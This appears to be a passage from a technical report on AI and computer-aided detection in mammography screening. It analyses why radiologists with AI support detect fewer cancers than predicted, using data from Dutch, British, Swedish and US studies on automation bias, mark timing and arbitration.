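The shortfall caused by shared difficulty is the independent-detection estimate minus the either-detects count. Both figures come from separate readings, so a reader's reaction to the AI can't affect either.

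The rest of the shortfall, from the either-detects count down to the aided sensitivity, arises only when readers see the output, and it has two parts:

correct marks not acted on = share of cancers marked × aided miss rate on marked cancers

extra misses of unmarked cancers = share of cancers unmarked × (aided miss rate − unaided miss rate on unmarked cancers)

These causes and shared difficulty add up exactly to the shortfall. Extra misses can be negative if readers find more unmarked cancers with AI than without it.

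The table applies this division to the CAD experiment and to the twelve Dutch radiologists whom Gommers and colleagues tested with current AI. Neither team published such a division, so the estimates were calculated for this report from their recall rates. The Dutch estimates depend on the cut-off above which a score counts as a mark, so the table gives two versions.

| | Early CAD | Dutch AI, scores of 80 or more count as marks | Dutch AI, scores of 60 or more count as marks |
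|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided sensitivity | 68.0% | 81.7% | 81.7% |
| Standalone sensitivity | 33.3% | 78.7% | 94.7% |
| Independent-detection estimate | 78.7% | 96.1% | 99.0% |
| Either-detects count | 71.3% | 89.9% | 97.1% |
| Aided sensitivity | 52.7% | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| **Shortfall, in percentage points** | **25.9** | **8.9** | **11.8** |
| Shared difficulty | 7.3 | 6.2 | 1.9 |
| Correct marks not acted on | 6.3 | 3.4 | 9.6 |
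| Extra misses of unmarked cancers | 12.3 | −0.8 | 0.3 |

Some columns appear to be off by 0.1 because of rounding.

### Thirty cancers read with early CAD

CAD correctly marked 10 of the 30 cancers. Readers without CAD recalled an average of 9.0 of those 10 and 11.4 of the other 20, for a total of 20.4, or 68%. If readers and CAD missed cancers independently, together they would detect 1 − 0.32 × 0.667, or 78.7%. The cancers detected by either readers or CAD were the 10 that CAD marked plus the 11.4 that only readers recalled, for a total of 21.4, or 71.3%.

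Readers with CAD recalled 8.1 of the marked cancers and 7.7 of the unmarked cancers. They therefore failed to act on 1.9 correct marks, which accounts for 6.3 points of the shortfall. They also missed 3.7 more unmarked cancers than readers without CAD. On these figures, those extra misses account for 12.3 points, almost half of the shortfall.

That share is probably much too high a measure of CAD's influence, because the readers with CAD were a different and apparently more cautious group. Halving the odds of recall would account for about 11 of the 12.3 points and for most of the drop from 9.0 to 8.1 in marked cancers recalled. Readers without CAD also missed one of those 10 cancers, so about half of the 6.3 points were misses that the mark might have prevented but didn't.

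The mix of cases also matters, because CAD had missed two thirds of these cancers. Readers' sensitivity for the missed cancers was about 18 points lower with CAD, which reduced their overall sensitivity by 12 points. If CAD had missed only about a third, as in the original trial, the same loss would have reduced overall sensitivity by 6 points. If CAD had marked 90% of the cancers, as an earlier evaluation of the product found, the reduction would have been less than 2 points.

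### Seventy-five cancers read with current AI

The Dutch experiment produced 900 AI-assisted readings of cancers and 900 unassisted ones. Gommers groups the results by the highest score the AI gave to any region of each woman's images.

| Highest AI score | Readings | Recalled without AI | Recalled with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 or more | 708 | 634 (89.5%) | 677 (95.6%) |
| 60 to 79 | 144 | 79 (54.9%) | 89 (61.8%) |
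| 40 to 59 | 48 | 22 (46%) | 19 (40%) |
| All cancers | 900 | 735 (81.7%) | 785 (87.2%) |

With a cut-off of 80, most of the shortfall comes from shared difficulty. With a cut-off of 60, nearly all the shortfall not due to shared difficulty comes from cancers that readers did not recall despite scores of 60 or more.

The twelve cancers with scores from 60 to 79 cause this change. Radiologists with AI failed to recall them in 55 of 144 readings. With the higher cut-off, those 55 readings count mainly as misses on cancers that both the AI and the reader found hard. With the lower one, they count as correct marks that readers didn't act on. At a cut-off of 40, the AI marks every cancer, the independent-detection estimate is 100%, and the entire shortfall of 12.8 points comes from correct marks that readers didn't act on. The size of each part therefore depends on the cut-off, even when the readers,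 images and decisions stay the same.

The cut-offs of 80 and 60 are both choices made for the calculation. The software also marked regions with lower scores, so the version with a cut-off of 60 is closer to what radiologists could see. But they also saw the scores, and a score of 62 is weaker evidence of cancer than a score of 95, so a radiologist who dismisses a mark with a score of 62 isn't disregarding a clear recommendation.

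Extra misses of unmarked cancers are close to zero in both versions, but there were so few unmarked cancers that this is weak evidence that AI did no harm. Only four cancers scored below 60, and their recalls fell from 22 without AI to 19 with it. The whole drop came from one cancer, a poorly defined mass in a 50-year-old woman, whom eight radiologists recalled without AI and four with it. Recalls of the other three cancers rose from 14 to 15.

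The scores apply to the whole case, so the AI's highest score may have come from a harmless region, while the cancer got a lower score or none. Radiologists who decided without switching on the marks didn't really overrule them. Because the test set was enriched and the readings followed a fixed order, a service can't apply these percentages directly to its own screening.

### A second Dutch experiment

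A later experiment in the thesis by Gommers avoids two of these problems. Nine Dutch radiologists read 150 mammograms with and without AI, and 75 of the mammograms had cancer. The order of the conditions was random, and the software marked only regions that scored at least 43, so the cut-off reflects what it displayed. In one AI condition the marks appeared on request, and in the other they were visible from the start.

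The published percentages imply that 66 cancers scored at least 43 and nine scored less.

| | Without AI | Marks on request | Marks visible from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled, 66 cancers scoring 43 or more | 79.6% | 83.8% | 80.8% |
| Recalled, 9 cancers scoring below 43 | 27.2% | 19.8% | 12.3% |
| Recalled, all 75 cancers | 73.3% | 76.1% | 72.6% |

The independent-detection estimate for this set is 96.8% and the either-detects count is 91.3%, so shared difficulty accounts for 5.5 points of the shortfall. Correct marks that readers didn't act on account for 14.2 points when the marks were on request and 16.9 when they were visible from the start, about 70% of the shortfall in both conditions. Extra misses of unmarked cancers add 0.9 and 1.8 points, respectively.

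These proportions would differ in routine screening. The researchers deliberately included many cases in which the AI was wrong, and 39 of the 75 healthy women had scores of 43 or more. Radiologists who see so many false marks have good reason to doubt a correct one. For a few of the 66 cancers, the score may also have come from a region other than the cancer. Even so, this set is better than either of the other two for dividing the shortfall among its causes, because it has a real display cut-off and the same readers in every condition.

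### Correct marks that readers overrule

Early studies of archived images showed that CAD could mark cancers readers had missed but, according to Health Imaging's *AJR*, they had not shown that radiologists could recognise when a mark was correct. To test this, Robert Nishikawa and colleagues had eight radiologists read 300 film mammograms with and without CAD in *Clinically missed cancer* (2012). Of these mammograms, 66 showed cancers missed in routine practice. With CAD, sensitivity rose by 9.9% and the number of women called back by 12.1%, but on average the radiologists ignored 71% of the correct marks.

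In their early estimate, Warren Burhenne and colleagues counted 89 missed cancers that CAD had marked and assumed that readers would act on every mark. If readers had ignored 71% of those marks, they would have found about 26 more cancers, and sensitivity would have risen from 79% to about 84% instead of 95%. This correction is rough because the 71% comes from another study, with different cases and readers.

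Readers had good reason to dismiss most early CAD marks. In an earlier evaluation that Alberdi and colleagues cite, the product used in the British trial placed an average of 2.06 marks per case, or about 2,060 per 1,000 women. If those women had 10 cancers, even two correct marks on each would total only 20, about 1% of all the marks. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, a review of screening technology, cites a study in which radiologists rejected 97.4% of CAD marks. Even when nearly all of those rejections are right, the few wrong ones can include most of the cancers that only CAD found.

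Current AI makes fewer false marks, so each mark should be more convincing. In the first Dutch experiment, radiologists' response depended strongly on the AI's score. With AI, misses fell from 74 to 31 (58%) for cancers scoring 80 or more, and from 65 to 55 (15%) for those scoring 60 to 79. These are net changes, because some radiologists recalled a cancer without AI and then missed it with AI.

Readers don't always recall a woman when the AI gives a high score to the correct location. One of the women was 67 and had a mass in her right breast that the AI scored at 80 or higher. Without AI, four of the twelve radiologists recalled her. With AI, those four and five others recalled her, but three still did not.

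Radiologists in the second Dutch experiment acted on fewer marks. They missed the 66 higher-scoring cancers in 121 of 594 readings without AI, 96 with marks on request and 114 with marks visible from the start, so the marks reduced misses by at most 21%. That reduction is closer to the early CAD result than one might expect from much better software, perhaps because so many of the marks in this set were false.

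These readers often seem to have looked at the cancers they missed. Only about 10 of the 115 misses with AI in the first Dutch experiment were search errors. Software that only points to a location would do little to prevent the other 105 or so, though some of those looks were so brief that the radiologist may not have registered the cancer.

### When the gain outweighs the loss

The sequential model also shows when AI raises a reader's sensitivity overall. Aided and unaided sensitivity are both weighted averages over marked and unmarked cancers, with the same weights. Subtracting one from the other gives:

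change in sensitivity = (AI sensitivity × gain on marked cancers) − (AI miss rate × loss on unmarked cancers)

Gain and loss are the changes in the share of those cancers that readers recall. AI therefore helps overall only if

gain on marked cancers × AI sensitivity > loss on unmarked cancers × AI miss rate

If the AI marks 90% of cancers and readers' sensitivity for the rest falls by 32 points, that loss lowers overall sensitivity by 0.10 × 32, or 3.2 points. For overall sensitivity to rise, readers must gain more than 3.2 ÷ 0.90, or about 3.6 points, on the marked cancers.

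| AI sensitivity | Gain needed on marked cancers to offset a 32-point loss |
|---|---|
| 65% | 17.2 points |
| 80% | 8.0 points |
| 90% | 3.6 points |
| 95% | 1.7 points |

The 65% in the first row is the AI's sensitivity in the test set of Taib and colleagues. A gain of 17 points may be impossible there, because readers already recall most of the cancers an AI marks. Readers without AI recalled 90% of the marked cancers in the early CAD set and 80% in the second Dutch experiment, so they could gain at most 10 and 20 points. According to Diagnostic Imaging (2026), correct AI suggestions did not change where or how long readers looked in the experiment by Taib's team. If so, any gain on marked cancers came mostly from readers judging them differently.

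In the second Dutch experiment, the AI marked 88% of the cancers. With marks on request, readers gained 4.2 points on those cancers and lost 7.4 on the rest. Weighted by each group's share of the cancers, that is a gain of 3.7 points and a loss of 0.9, for a net gain of 2.8. With marks visible from the start, readers gained 1.2 points on the marked cancers and lost 14.8 on the rest, for a weighted net loss of 0.7. Neither net change was statistically significant, and the losses on unmarked cancers are based on only nine cancers.

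When readers and the AI tend to miss the same cancers, readers gain less from the AI's flags, but they also lose less if they overlook what it doesn't flag. In the British simulation by Kelly and colleagues, the first reader had found only about a tenth of the cancers that the AI didn't flag. Missing all of them would have lowered overall sensitivity by about 5 points. Acting on every cancer that only the AI had flagged would have raised it by about 15 points, so readers could have gained overall by acting on more than about a third of those cancers. In the test set used by Taib and colleagues, readers without AI recalled 71% of the cancers the AI had missed, so they had far more to lose.

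The rule gives every cancer equal weight and doesn't count false alarms, so a reader could satisfy it by recalling every woman with a mark. It also can't show whether AI helps readers find slow-growing cancers while making them miss dangerous ones.

### Whether better AI shrinks the problem

Strigini and colleagues use an invented example to show what improving the software would achieve. In the example, 90% of the cancers in routine screening are easy and 10% are difficult. CAD misses 7% of the easy ones and 41% of the difficult ones.

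| | Easy cancers | Difficult cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Reader's miss rate with a mark | 14% | 40% |
| Reader's miss rate without a mark | 18% | 90% |

The reader misses 18.9% of the cancers. Cutting CAD's misses on easy cancers by 90% lowers this only to 18.7%, because a mark makes little difference to whether the reader catches those. The same improvement on difficult cancers lowers it to 17.1%. Even if CAD marked every cancer, the reader would still miss 16.6%. Once CAD is fairly good, most of the cancers the reader still misses have been marked, and better detection doesn't reduce those misses unless it also makes the marks more convincing.

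This forecast depends on readers responding to newly marked cancers as they did to similar ones that the software already marked. Strigini and colleagues call the difference between the two conditional miss rates the software's "importance index" for a class of cancers, but warn that it may only show that the reader and the software fail on the same difficult cases within the class. In the first Dutch experiment, for example, radiologists recalled 96% of the cancers scoring 80 or more, but only 62% of those scoring 60 to 79. If a new version of the AI moved the second group above 80, radiologists might recall more of those cancers, but probably not 96%, because they would still be harder to see.

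Readers may also become less attentive as the AI improves. If the AI marks 90% of cancers and readers' detection of the unmarked ones falls by 32 points, overall detection falls by 3.2 points. Suppose a better AI marks 96%, and readers rely on it so completely that they find none of the unmarked cancers. If they would have found 71% of those unaided, as in the experiment by Taib and colleagues, overall detection falls by 0.04 × 71, or 2.8 points. Complete reliance on the better AI would therefore reduce overall detection slightly less than partial reliance on the weaker one, although a woman whose cancer went unmarked would be less likely to have it found than with the weaker AI.

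Complete reliance becomes more dangerous if the AI gets worse and readers don't notice. If its sensitivity fell back to 90%, for example after a change of scanner, readers who had stopped searching would lose 7.1 points instead of 3.2.

Strigini and colleagues saw two possibilities. Readers might sense that the software had become more reliable and unconsciously pay less attention, or they might see too few of its misses to notice any change. The second seems more likely, at least as far as readers learn from their own cases. The Dutch radiologists in the first experiment read a median of 11,000 screens a year, and the Dutch programme finds about 7 cancers per 1,000 screens, so a typical radiologist sees about 80 detectable cancers a year. An AI that marks 90% of them misses about eight, while one that marks 95% misses about four, and the radiologist learns only of the misses that someone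 eventually finds. Few people could notice that difference from experience, so a product's reputation may affect their attention more than its actual misses do.

Readers see false marks every day, and seeing fewer of them may increase their trust in unmarked images. Suppose 10 of 1,000 women have cancer, and the AI marks 90% of the cancers and 10% of the healthy women's images. About 1 in 890 women with unmarked images then has cancer. If the AI marks 99% of cancers instead, it is about 1 in 8,900. Spending less time on unmarked images is sensible when cancer is this unlikely, so warnings alone can't easily discourage reliance on the AI.

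Readers also lose more accuracy by overruling an AI when the AI is better. Gommers and colleagues measured accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen cancer gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen healthy case. It was 0.93 for the radiologists alone, 0.97 for the radiologists with AI and 0.99 for the AI alone. The radiologists would probably have done better on this set of cases by following the AI more closely. However, they read without the earlier mammograms they would normally have for comparison, and the AI may be less accurate in routine screening.

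Better AI should reduce the total number of cancers that readers miss because they rely on it, even if readers become more likely to miss each unmarked cancer. It would do less to prevent readers from dismissing correct marks, which already accounts for more of the shortfall than reliance does in the second Dutch experiment. The main uncertainty is how much readers' attention would fall, since none of the experiments described here tested the same readers with AIs of different quality.

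Developers can also reduce the number of unmarked cancers by lowering the cut-off for marking, but this adds false marks. According to AuntMinnie, Taib's team advises vendors to prioritize reducing missed cancers, because readers can often dismiss false marks, but to do so without increasing the number of marks. In the team's experiment, the median reading time was 25 seconds for cases without marks and 34 seconds for cases with four or more. More false marks could also make readers less willing to act on correct ones, which would reduce the gain on marked cancers.

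In a press release from RSNA, the North American radiology society, Gommers suggested using AI more selectively. Her team is developing ways to predict when the AI's output is uncertain, so that a service could use it only where it is likely to help. Withholding uncertain output might prevent low scores from falsely reassuring readers, but it would also remove some useful marks. In the first Dutch experiment, radiologists gained about 7 points with AI on cancers scoring 60 to 79, slightly more than on those with higher scores.

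## Whether changing when AI is shown keeps the readings separate

If a screening service hides the AI's marks until the reader has finished searching, the marks can't draw attention away from unmarked tissue during the search. A service can go further and run the AI as a separate reading whose result the first reader never sees. Both arrangements aim to make the reader work as they would without AI, which the either-detects count assumes. Under either arrangement, the reader and the AI can still miss the same lesions, because some lesions are hard for both to detect.

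### What each arrangement protects

The woman in the earlier example has a faint cancer in her left breast and an AI mark on harmless calcium in her right. In second-reader use, the mark appears too late to shorten the search of the left breast. But a reader who was inclined to recall her because of the faint mass may still clear her after seeing that the software did not mark it.

According to *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, the FDA's early rules for CAD required radiologists to interpret a mammogram before seeing the CAD marks and not to disregard a finding because CAD had missed it. Such instructions may not be enough. In the experiment by Pesapane's team, radiologists who had already read a mammogram correctly still switched to the wrong answer in about a third of readings after seeing wrong AI advice. A service could instead store the first decision and let the AI add recalls but never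 cancel them, as in the live part of the GEMINI study.

| Arrangement | Can marks affect the first search? | Can the AI output lead to the loss of a cancer the reader found? | Who decides about a cancer that only the AI found? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concurrent use | Yes | Yes | The same reader |
| Second-reader use | No | Yes, unless the first recall is final | The same reader |
| Separate reading with arbitration | No | Yes, if arbitrators side with the AI | The arbitrators |
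| Separate reading with recall if either flags the case | No | No | Nobody, because recall is automatic |

Only automatic recall turns every correct flag into a recall, but it also recalls many more healthy women. Even then, knowing that software will check the same images could affect the reader's first search.

### Searching with a safety net

In *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?*, Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues (2019) tested whether people search less thoroughly when they expect help afterwards. They recruited 52 people who were not expert readers. Each person searched 100 synthetic images for clusters of microcalcifications, tiny specks of calcium that can be a sign of breast cancer. They did this once without CAD and once with CAD prompts that appeared after an initial unaided search. The researchers tracked the eye movements of 48 of the 52.

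Before any prompt appeared, observers covered less of the image in the CAD condition than in the condition without CAD. Neither condition showed marks at that stage, so observers probably covered less because they were counting on the prompts to come. The average drop, calculated from the published test statistic, was about 0.8 standard deviations, which suggests that a large majority of the observers searched less.

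Observers searched less, but this did not clearly make them miss more targets. With CAD, they found more of the targets it marked, and the difference for unmarked targets was small enough to be due to chance. The second look may have let them find targets they missed on the first. Similarly, in the second laboratory experiment by Drew's team, coverage fell without a measurable rise in misses. Neither experiment tested screening radiologists.

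A less thorough first search would also distort tests of the software. In a common design, readers record an opinion, switch on the marks and record a second opinion, and researchers treat the first opinion as the unaided result. Suppose a reader would find 80 of 100 cancers without CAD, finds only 77 in the first search when expecting CAD, and reaches 82 after seeing the marks. The test would show a gain of five cancers when the real gain is two. Du-Crow and colleagues advise researchers to allow for this when estimating the benefit of CAD.

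The same expectation could affect a reader when AI reads the images separately, even if the reader never sees its output. Readers in ordinary double reading also know that a colleague will look at the images, so replacing the colleague with AI might make them more or less careful, depending on which they trust more.

### Searching first or seeing marks at once

Searching before the marks appear could be less thorough than reading without CAD and still be better than searching with the marks already on the screen. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) compared these two ways of showing marks. The participants were 20 young adults with no training in reading mammograms. In each condition they viewed 1,000 mammograms, 100 of which contained a cancer that Kunar had inserted. Of those 100, the simulated CAD marked the cancer in 60, marked only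 the wrong place in 20 and placed no mark in 20. It also marked a quarter of the images without cancer.

Participants missed 29% of the cancers when the marks were visible from the start, and 21% when they searched and answered first, then saw the marks and answered again. False alarms did not rise.

Searching before seeing the CAD marks clearly helped only on images where CAD had marked the wrong place. It made no significant difference on images with no marks. On correctly marked cancers, it raised misses from 6% to 11%, perhaps because people who had already answered "no cancer" were reluctant to change their minds.

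That improvement may overstate how many cancers participants saw, because they reported only whether an image contained a cancer, not where it was. Their second answer took about half a second on average, too little time for a careful new search. Kunar thinks participants probably saw the mark and assumed the software had found something they had missed. The mark was in the wrong place, but the image contained a cancer, so "cancer present" counted as correct. A standard measure of how well people distinguish images with and without cancer showed no overall difference between the two conditions. Participants seem mainly to have become more willing to answer "cancer present", although, puzzlingly, their false alarms did not increase.

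Whether a service should accept more misses on marked cancers depends on how many cancers the software marks. If it marks 60%, as in Kunar's experiment, a loss of 5 percentage points on those cancers lowers overall sensitivity by 3 points, and readers' sensitivity for unmarked cancers must rise by 7.5 points to make up for it. If an AI marks 90%, the same loss lowers overall sensitivity by 4.5 points, and sensitivity for unmarked cancers must rise by 45 points. Searching first therefore becomes harder to justify on sensitivity alone as AI improves, unless readers learn to take late marks more seriously.

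Kunar saw the results as evidence against the concern Du-Crow's team raised. But both of Kunar's conditions included CAD, so the results can't show whether people searched less thoroughly than they would have without it.

### When readers choose whether to look

In another experiment in the same paper, a separately recruited group searched and answered first, then chose whether to see the marks. They looked at the marks in only 34% of trials, and not significantly more often when a cancer was present, so in most trials the marks could neither help nor mislead them. They missed 32% of the cancers, compared with 26% when marks appeared automatically, but their false alarm rate was lower, at 17% compared with 30%.

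These figures are a poor guide to how often a radiologist would open the marks. Kunar had to discard about 14% of the answers because they came within 0.2 seconds, too fast for any real search. In an earlier experiment that Kunar describes, Hupse's team found that readers detected masses in mammograms more effectively when they could consult CAD interactively than when prompts appeared automatically. That experiment used an enriched test set and showed readers some of the same mammograms more than once.

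Radiologists, too, can leave correct AI findings unused when using the AI is optional. In *The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography*, radiologists who could choose whether to use AI found 90.0% of 567 fractures on X-rays, while the AI alone found 93.5%. The AI had detected all 57 fractures that the radiologists missed. The radiologists may have dismissed those findings or never consulted them, and these problems have different remedies. The radiologists also found all 37 fractures that the AI missed, so at least one of the two found every counted fracture. This probably reflects how the researchers confirmed fractures, since they could easily have left out a fracture that neither reported.

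### Timing tested with screening radiologists

The second Dutch experiment, reported in *Automation Bias and Timing of Artificial Intelligence Decision Support in Screening Mammography* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, 2026), tested timing with nine radiologists who read mammograms for a living. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. Each radiologist read every case under three conditions, at least 18 days apart: no AI, AI marks on request, and AI marks visible from the start.

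The researchers separated the 48 cases with misleading AI scores from the rest. A score was misleading if it was below 43 for a woman with cancer (9 cases), or 43 or higher for a woman without (39 cases). The table uses the same measure of accuracy as the first Dutch experiment, and guessing would score 0.5.

| Accuracy of the radiologists | Without AI | Marks on request | Marks visible from the start |
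|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 cases | 0.800 | 0.830 | 0.829 |
| 102 cases with a correct AI score | 0.899 | 0.967 | 0.970 |
| 48 cases with a misleading AI score | 0.383 | 0.230 | 0.213 |

Even without AI, the radiologists did worse than guessing on the 48 misleading cases. They tended to rate the healthy women's images as more suspicious than the cancers, as the software had. The shared difficulty is extreme here because the researchers chose these cases because the AI had misread them. Seeing the AI output lowered the radiologists' accuracy further, by a similar amount whether the marks appeared on request or immediately.

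The recall rates given earlier for the nine cancers with low scores fell less with marks on request than with marks visible from the start. This suggests that delay might help, but with so few cancers, the difference could be due to chance.

The experiment did not fully test hiding the AI, however, because in both AI conditions the screen showed a risk category as soon as the radiologist opened the case. A category of "low" meant that no region had reached the cut-off for a mark. For the nine cancers with low scores, radiologists could therefore know before they began to search that there were no marks, even if they never clicked the button. The marks-on-request condition hid only where the AI had found something suspicious. Gommers and colleagues call for research on withholding the category too.

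The timing of the AI output made little difference to reading speed. Radiologists averaged 35 seconds per case with either form of AI and 32 seconds without it, a difference that could be due to chance. All nine wanted AI support, and seven preferred the marks on request. Three of those seven would also have preferred to see the category only on request, which is closer to second-reader use than either form tested.

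### Warning readers that the AI makes mistakes

A warning costs less than changing the software, but laboratory results are mixed. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, ran three experiments with medically untrained participants. In the first, they told half of the 40 participants that CAD greatly helps people find cancers, and the other half that CAD was likely to make them miss a cancer if they used it incorrectly. The message had no effect on performance.

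The second experiment used stronger messages and told people to use CAD or to ignore it. Participants who received the warning made fewer false alarms, missed fewer targets when CAD had marked the wrong place, and still benefited from correct marks. Half of the images in both experiments contained a target. When Kunar and Watson repeated the strong warning with targets in only 10% of images, it reduced false alarms but not misses.

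Cancer is far rarer still in screening, so the third experiment, which is the least encouraging, is the most relevant. The comparison groups had also heard CAD praised, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of a warning on readers who have been told nothing. And a reader can't learn from a general warning which of the day's images contains a cancer the AI has missed.

### Arbitration of cancers that only the AI flagged

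When the AI reads separately, the first reader doesn't see its marks, but someone still has to settle disagreements. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, for example, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI result. Cases went to a consensus meeting, where the AI result was available, if either radiologist found them suspicious or the AI gave them its top score of 10. The either-detects count includes every cancer that reaches the meeting, while the service finds only those chosen there for investigation.

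ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study of 54,991 women, used a similar arrangement. Karin Dembrower and colleagues later analysed what happened to about 5,500 cases that went to consensus discussion. Radiology Business' *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling* gives the main figures:

| Who flagged the case | Recalled after discussion | Cancer among those recalled |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% |
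| AI only | 4.6% | 22% |
| One radiologist and AI | 38.6% | 25% |

For every 1,000 cases that only the AI flagged, the panel recalled 46 women, about 10 of whom had cancer. For every 1,000 that only one radiologist flagged, it recalled 142 women, about 5 of whom had cancer. A flag from the AI alone was therefore about twice as likely to lead to a cancer diagnosis, even though the panel recalled women about a third as often.

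The panel may have dismissed further cancers among the other 954 of each 1,000 AI-only cases, but these percentages can't show how many. If the panel recalled only the women with the most convincing AI findings, that would partly explain a high cancer rate among them. The women it cleared had no immediate further tests, so any cancers among them would be found only later.

German radiologists faced a similar choice in routine screening, where an alert prompted them to reconsider a case. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, the software showed this alert in 2,233 of 260,739 examinations. Radiologists rejected 1,156 alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. About one accepted alert in five led to a cancer diagnosis, so even a much lower rate among the rejected alerts would mean several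 missed cancers.

With long follow-up, researchers can count the cancers that arbitrators dismiss. In the British simulation by Warren and colleagues, arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer or later developed it. Thirteen of these cancers were found at the original screen, 28 appeared as interval cancers and 52 were found at the next screen. One of the two centres sent every proposed recall to arbitration, so the first human reader had also flagged some of these women.

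The published percentages convert to approximate numbers of women out of the 723 with cancer:

| | Two human readers | One human reader and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by at least one | 403 | 473 |
| Recalled after arbitration | 347 | 356 |
| Lost at arbitration | 56 | 117 |

The pairing with AI began with about 70 more cancers and ended with about 9 more. Of the 117 cancers it lost, the AI had flagged 93, and only the first reader had flagged the other 24. So even when the readings are separate and the AI has no effect on how the first reader searches, the final count can fall well below the number of cancers that either the reader or the AI detected.

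Arbitration was hard because 8,148 of the 8,732 cases the arbitrators read had no cancer. They correctly overruled 74% of the AI's flags on healthy women. Judging by its reported detection rates, the AI also flagged about 105 interval and next-round cancers, and the arbitrators overruled 80 of those flags, or 76%. Arbitration therefore hardly distinguished the AI's correct flags on cancers that the original screening had missed from its false flags on healthy women.

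Many of those decisions were reasonable given what the arbitrators could see. The AI had often marked only the wrong place, and false marks averaged 1.27 per case among the 93 women, compared with 0.52 among all women with cancer. But in 24 women the AI had marked only the cancer, so misplaced or distracting marks don't explain why the arbitrators dismissed those cases.

Earlier mammograms may explain some of these cases. Arbitrators had an earlier mammogram for 75% of the 93 women, compared with 51% of all cases arbitrated in the AI pathway. A lesion that looks unchanged after three years seems less dangerous, and the arbitrators knew the AI did not analyse earlier images. They also saw no confidence scores for the AI's marks. By the end of the study, 15 of the 21 readers who answered a survey said they only "somewhat trusted" the software.

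Panels dismiss cancers that human readers flag, too. In the Swiss programme studied in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, radiologists had noticed an abnormality at the previous screen and discussed it in consensus for 26.1% of women who later had an interval cancer. They investigated only about half of these women further, and found no cancer. Some of the abnormalities may have been unrelated to the later cancer. Likewise, a later cancer doesn't prove that dismissing an AI finding was a mistake. In *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, researchers reviewed cancers diagnosed after readers had dismissed a positive AI finding, and knew of only a few definite reader errors.

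An AI flag can also help reviewers catch a cancer that people have already dismissed. In the GEMINI study, de Vries and colleagues found 11 additional cancers with AI under their main workflow. Four of them had already gone through arbitration after ordinary double reading, and reviewers recalled the women only after the AI prompted another look.

Better information might make arbitrators more willing to accept correct flags. Warren and colleagues suggest showing the type of lesion and a confidence value for each mark, letting the AI compare earlier images, and reducing false marks. According to AuntMinnieEurope, Dembrower proposes regular sessions in which radiologists revisit cases that the AI flagged to learn when to trust it. Warren's team also raises the possibility of sending cases with very high AI confidence straight to recall. That would prevent arbitrators from dismissing those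 cases, but it would help less with faint cancers if the AI gives them only moderate scores.

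## What screening results show about predicted and actual gains

Warren Burhenne and colleagues calculated in 2000 that CAD marks could raise radiologists' sensitivity from 79% to 95%. US clinics soon tested this prediction on a large scale, because in 2002 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, increased its payment for mammograms read with CAD. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) reports that radiologists used CAD for less than 5% of US screening mammograms in 2001. By 2008 they used it for 74% of those in the Medicare population.

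### CAD in routine screening

Joshua Fenton's team studied screening at 43 facilities in three US states from 1998 to 2002. AuntMinnie's *NEJM study pans CAD, draws attention and criticism* (2007) reports that the data covered more than 222,000 women, 2,351 of whom had breast cancer. Seven of the facilities introduced CAD during those years, so the team could compare their results before and after.

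*Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (Gilbert, Astley and colleagues, 2008) reports a randomised trial with 31,057 women at three centres in England. Most of the women had their mammograms read once by two people without CAD and once by one person with it.

Lehman and colleagues studied a later period, 2003 to 2009, when radiologists had more experience with CAD and were reading digital images instead of film. They compared 495,818 mammograms read with CAD to 129,807 read without it. The readers were 271 radiologists at 66 US facilities.

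| | Comparison | Sensitivity | Recall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fenton's team | Before CAD → after CAD | 80.4% → 84.0% | 10.1% → 13.2% |
| Gilbert and colleagues | Two readers → one reader with CAD | 87.7% → 87.2% | 3.4% → 3.9% |
| Lehman and colleagues | Without CAD → with CAD | 87.3% → 85.3% | 9.1% → 8.7% |

None of the differences in sensitivity was large enough to rule out chance. Fenton's estimate is the least precise, because only 156 women with cancer had their mammograms read with CAD. The true sensitivity could plausibly have been anywhere from 77% to 89%, all below the predicted 95%.

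The English trial is the most favourable to CAD, since one reader with CAD did about as well as two readers. But it compared CAD with a second reader rather than with no help, so it doesn't show how much CAD added to one person's reading. Gommers's analysis of English screens found that a second reader also adds much less than the formula predicts.

The formula also predicts far higher sensitivity than the 85.3% Lehman's radiologists achieved with CAD. Without CAD, they missed 12.7% of cancers. If CAD had marked 77% of those, as it did in Warren Burhenne's set, and the radiologists had acted on every mark, sensitivity would have reached about 97%. It would have reached about 90% even if CAD had marked only a quarter of them.

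Of these radiologists, 107 read some mammograms with CAD and others without it. Their sensitivity was 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without, a statistically significant difference. But this is weak evidence that CAD made them miss cancers, because they read only 45,990 mammograms without it. At the cancer rate for all the mammograms read without CAD, about 230 of those women had cancer, so the gap of 6.3 points amounts to about 14 cancers. The radiologists also often used CAD at one site and not at another, and the women at those sites may have differed in ways the analysis could not adjust for. Lehman and colleagues also advise caution about this result.

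Some studies found a benefit. Matthew Gromet compared single reading, single reading with CAD and double reading, and found that CAD raised a single reader's sensitivity with only a small increase in recalls, according to AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* (2008). Lehman and colleagues put the most optimistic estimate at a 20% increase in sensitivity. One of the studies behind that estimate had radiologists record an opinion before seeing the CAD marks and another immediately afterwards. Du-Crow and colleagues warned that this design can exaggerate the gain if readers relax their first search.

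### Why CAD added so little

Reduced search is one possible reason for these results, and false marks are another. Lehman and colleagues calculate that even under the optimistic estimate, radiologists would find only about one more cancer per 1,000 women screened, while CAD would place 2,000 to 4,000 false marks on those women's images.

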